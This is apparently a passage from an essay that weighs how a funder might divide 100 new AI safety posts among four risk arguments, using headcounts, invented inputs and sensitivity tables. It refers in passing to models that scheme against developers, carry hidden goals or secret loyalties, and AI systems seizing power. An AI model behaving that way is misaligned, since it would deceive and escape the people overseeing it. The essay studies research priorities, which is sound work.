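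Some participants read a control text, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from the top for being compelling and third from the bottom for raising people's estimates. So a text can score well for being compelling without making any argument about AI risk.

The arguments from human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and speed raised participants' estimates the most, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last. But only about 45 people read each text, and the typical argument moved about nine of them up and seven down, which is too few for a reliable ranking. Expert opinion may have ranked last because participants reasoned well. Their estimates averaged 24%, and they read that experts often say about 5%, so those who trusted the experts should have moved down.

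Neither audience's verdict is good evidence that an argument is sound. The Americans had a few minutes, and most had no special knowledge of the subject. The forum's readers knew much more, but many spent time there because they already found some of these arguments convincing. If a good score in such a poll has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, it would raise the probability that the argument is sound from 20% to 22%.

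### How many people work on each danger

The researchers working on each argument are also hard to count, because research teams form around methods and each method may be relevant to several arguments. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) roughly estimates the full-time staff of dozens of research programmes, based on about two hours' work on each. More than 500 people "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting models until they behave as intended. Between 30 and 60 test whether models scheme against their developers, and between 5 and 50 work on controlling models that might. Another 10 to 50 test what models know about biological and chemical weapons, and 20 to 25 study how groups of AI systems interact.

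Conference papers show a similar imbalance. Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences for *Whose Safety?*, a study of how little AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Of the 2,182 published over those six years, 761 were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 19 about groups of AI systems, 14 about scheming and deception, and one about biological risk.

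The growth rate depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Brainrot* (2026) reports a keyword search that found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, more than a threefold increase. The search included topics such as discrimination and hate speech, which Silva put under ethics. Silva found 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined, which implies at least tenfold growth by 2025.

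Fewer people seem to work on the danger that a small group could use AI to take power. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar reports knowing of "a few dozen people" who do, and says that even fewer work on it full-time. According to *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, three organisations account for most of this work.

### Four arguments and the checks

Four of the ten arguments are different enough to compare. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, and the second is AI systems with goals that conflict with ours. Catastrophic tools are an example of the first route and non-aligned agents of the second. Human non-alignment can lead to disaster without an accident, even if the AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Multi-agent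 dynamics can lead to disaster even if nobody intends any harm.

The next table applies the checks to these four arguments. A dagger (†) marks an invented input. Each argument starts with a 20%† chance of being sound, and each independent supporter adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5†.

| | Non-aligned agents | Catastrophic tools | Human non-alignment | Multi-agent dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
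| What the figures count | Staff on iterative alignment, scheming and control | Staff who test models' knowledge of weapons | People who work on AI-enabled power concentration | Staff who study groups of AI systems |
| Number used | 573 | 30 | 36 | 22 |
| Effective number of supporters, minus opponents | 3† | 2† | 1† | 1† |
| Signs of a cascade | Surge of attention in September 2026 | None known | Few organisations, so probably shared sources | None known |
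| Likely reasons for growth | Demand for well-behaved products, the July break-in, copying | Models' strong results on biology tests | A new topic finding its first researchers | Wider use of AI agents that deal with one another |
| Adjusted probability of being sound | 46% | 36% | 27% | 27% |

The staff numbers are midpoints of the published ranges, except that 573 includes 500 for iterative alignment and 36 is a guess at what "a few dozen" means.

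The effective numbers are guesses because nobody has counted the people who examined these arguments and rejected them. AI Impacts names four people who probably endorse the first argument and three each for the second and third, but it doesn't list people who don't endorse them. Counting published critics would be a poor substitute, since Swoboda and colleagues found very little rigorous academic work on the sceptical side.

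The 573 employees count as only three supporters here, because employment figures don't show what people believe. The surge of attention after Jacob Coxon's resignation also adds little, since it grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Many of the people who spoke up had heard from the same few people.

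### Four ways to divide 100 new posts

Suppose a funder can pay for 100 more researchers. The first rule divides them in proportion to the number of people already working on each argument. The second divides them according to each argument's recent growth, and the third gives each argument an equal share. The fourth places each researcher where one more would add the most, using Kitcher's formula with k = 0.01†, which gives 100 people working on a sound argument a 63% chance of preventing the disaster. The example starts with all four disasters equally bad†.

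The growth rule uses the number of people who joined each line in the past year. No source gives this number for each argument, so the example assumes 120†, 6†, 12† and 11†. In December 2026, Garg sorted the projects at four training programmes by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Repeating that count every year would be one way to get real figures.

| Rule | Non-aligned agents | Catastrophic tools | Human non-alignment | Multi-agent dynamics |
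|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 87 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Recent growth, in people | 81 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Recent growth, in per cent | 13 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Gain from one more researcher | 0 | 52 | 17 | 31 |

A funder who wants to "follow the growth" could back the line that gained the most people or the line that grew by the largest percentage, and these two rules give nearly opposite results. The largest line gained the most people, but the smallest doubled, so the funder can justify almost any choice.

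Under the last rule, no posts go to the argument that is most likely to be sound. Because 573 people already work on it, one more would add about 0.0015 percentage points to the chance of preventing a disaster, compared with 0.27 points for the first new person on catastrophic tools. The argument would get no posts even if it were certain to be sound.

### Which guesses change the answer

Some of the doubtful inputs hardly affect the answer. If k is half or twice as large for every line, catastrophic tools still get the most posts and non-aligned agents still get none. Other inputs change the answer completely. Each row below uses the last rule, with only the change described.

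| What changes | Non-aligned agents | Catastrophic tools | Human non-alignment | Multi-agent dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 52 | 17 | 31 |
| Non-aligned agents are certainly a sound argument† | 0 | 52 | 17 | 31 |
| Only 73 of the 573 really work on that danger† | 25 | 43 | 9 | 23 |
| Only 73 do, and the danger is three times as bad† | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Another 100 people already work on catastrophic tools† | 0 | 0 | 43 | 57 |
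| A tenth of the 573 also help with human non-alignment† | 0 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Disaster from multi-agent dynamics is a tenth as likely† | 0 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

The 73 are the people who work on scheming and control. Whether the other 500 belong in the count depends on what researchers could learn from their work. Training a model to be polite may provide no evidence about how it would behave if it could take control, or it may be the best practice anyone can get at making such a model safe.

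The row that adds 100 people working on catastrophic tools is quite plausible, because Arb Research left out work on misuse and policy. The row on shared work is also quite plausible. Hadshar points out that some of the conditions that would let AI systems seize power would also help the people who control them. A test that finds hidden goals in a model could also reveal a model that someone has secretly made loyal to its owner.

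The last row uses a guess from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In gradual disempowerment, which is related to the multi-agent argument, people slowly lose influence without any AI system seizing power. The essay puts this at about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and using that one critic's guess moves 31 posts.

The model also assumes that every new researcher helps. Hadshar thinks badly executed plans against power concentration could backfire, and recommends that most people keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly. A funder who agrees would want only a few well-placed people working on human non-alignment, even if the model assigned 40 people to it.

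By contrast, better estimates of soundness matter only after the headcount is clear. Suppose the supporters of the argument about non-aligned agents amount to ten independent opinions instead of three, which would raise its probability to 94%. The argument still gets no new posts if all 573 people are counted, but it gets about 75 instead of 25 if only 73 are.

### A minimum share, then a small study

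Since the answer can range from none to 96, assigning all 100 people based on the first guesses would be reckless. A more cautious funder could assign ten people to each argument, investigate the inputs that matter most, and then place the other 60 where they would add the most. The next table compares this approach with the other rules in three cases. A score of 1 means preventing one disaster for certain, and in the last column a disaster from non-aligned agents counts as three.

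| Rule | All 573 count | Only 73 count | Only 73 count, and the danger is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Recent growth, in people | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Recent growth, in per cent | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Equal shares | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Gain from one more researcher, on the first guesses | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ten each, then a study, then the rest | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

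The rule based on the first guesses must score best in the first column, because the score uses the same guesses. It does badly in the third, where headcount happens to be almost perfect. Starting with ten posts each loses little in any of the three cases, provided the study shows which case is real. If the study shows nothing, the funder can divide the remaining 60 posts evenly, and the resulting equal shares are never the worst choice here.

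On the first guesses, non-aligned agents should get no new posts if more than about 33 of the 500 people in iterative alignment are actually working on that danger. If the danger is three times as bad, the threshold is about 143. A study that interviewed 50 of the 500, chosen at random, would often be enough to tell whether the true number is above or below each threshold.

An argument should keep its minimum share, even if it falls out of fashion, until someone refutes it by naming a false premise or a faulty step that its adherents can't repair. The sudden-jump argument would keep its share, because most of its supporters seem to have moved on without finding such a flaw. Arguments that the same research would test should share one minimum. Otherwise, anyone could win more posts for work on non-aligned agents by listing the second-species and inferiority arguments separately.

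A critic could fairly say that this presents guesses as measurements. Most of the important inputs are marked with a dagger, yet "52, 17 and 31" looks like a finding. A funder may trust the table more than a hunch based on the same evidence, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it.

The complaint is right about the figure of 52, which nobody should defend over 40 or 60. But a funder who avoids numbers still has to guess how much the next researcher would add, and can't easily tell which of those guesses matter. People constantly debate whether the most popular argument is sound, but in this example the answer made no difference until somebody had settled what 500 people do at work. To avoid choosing inputs that give a preferred answer, the funder can ask someone who disagrees to fill in the values marked with daggers independently, and start with the posts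 that both versions recommend.
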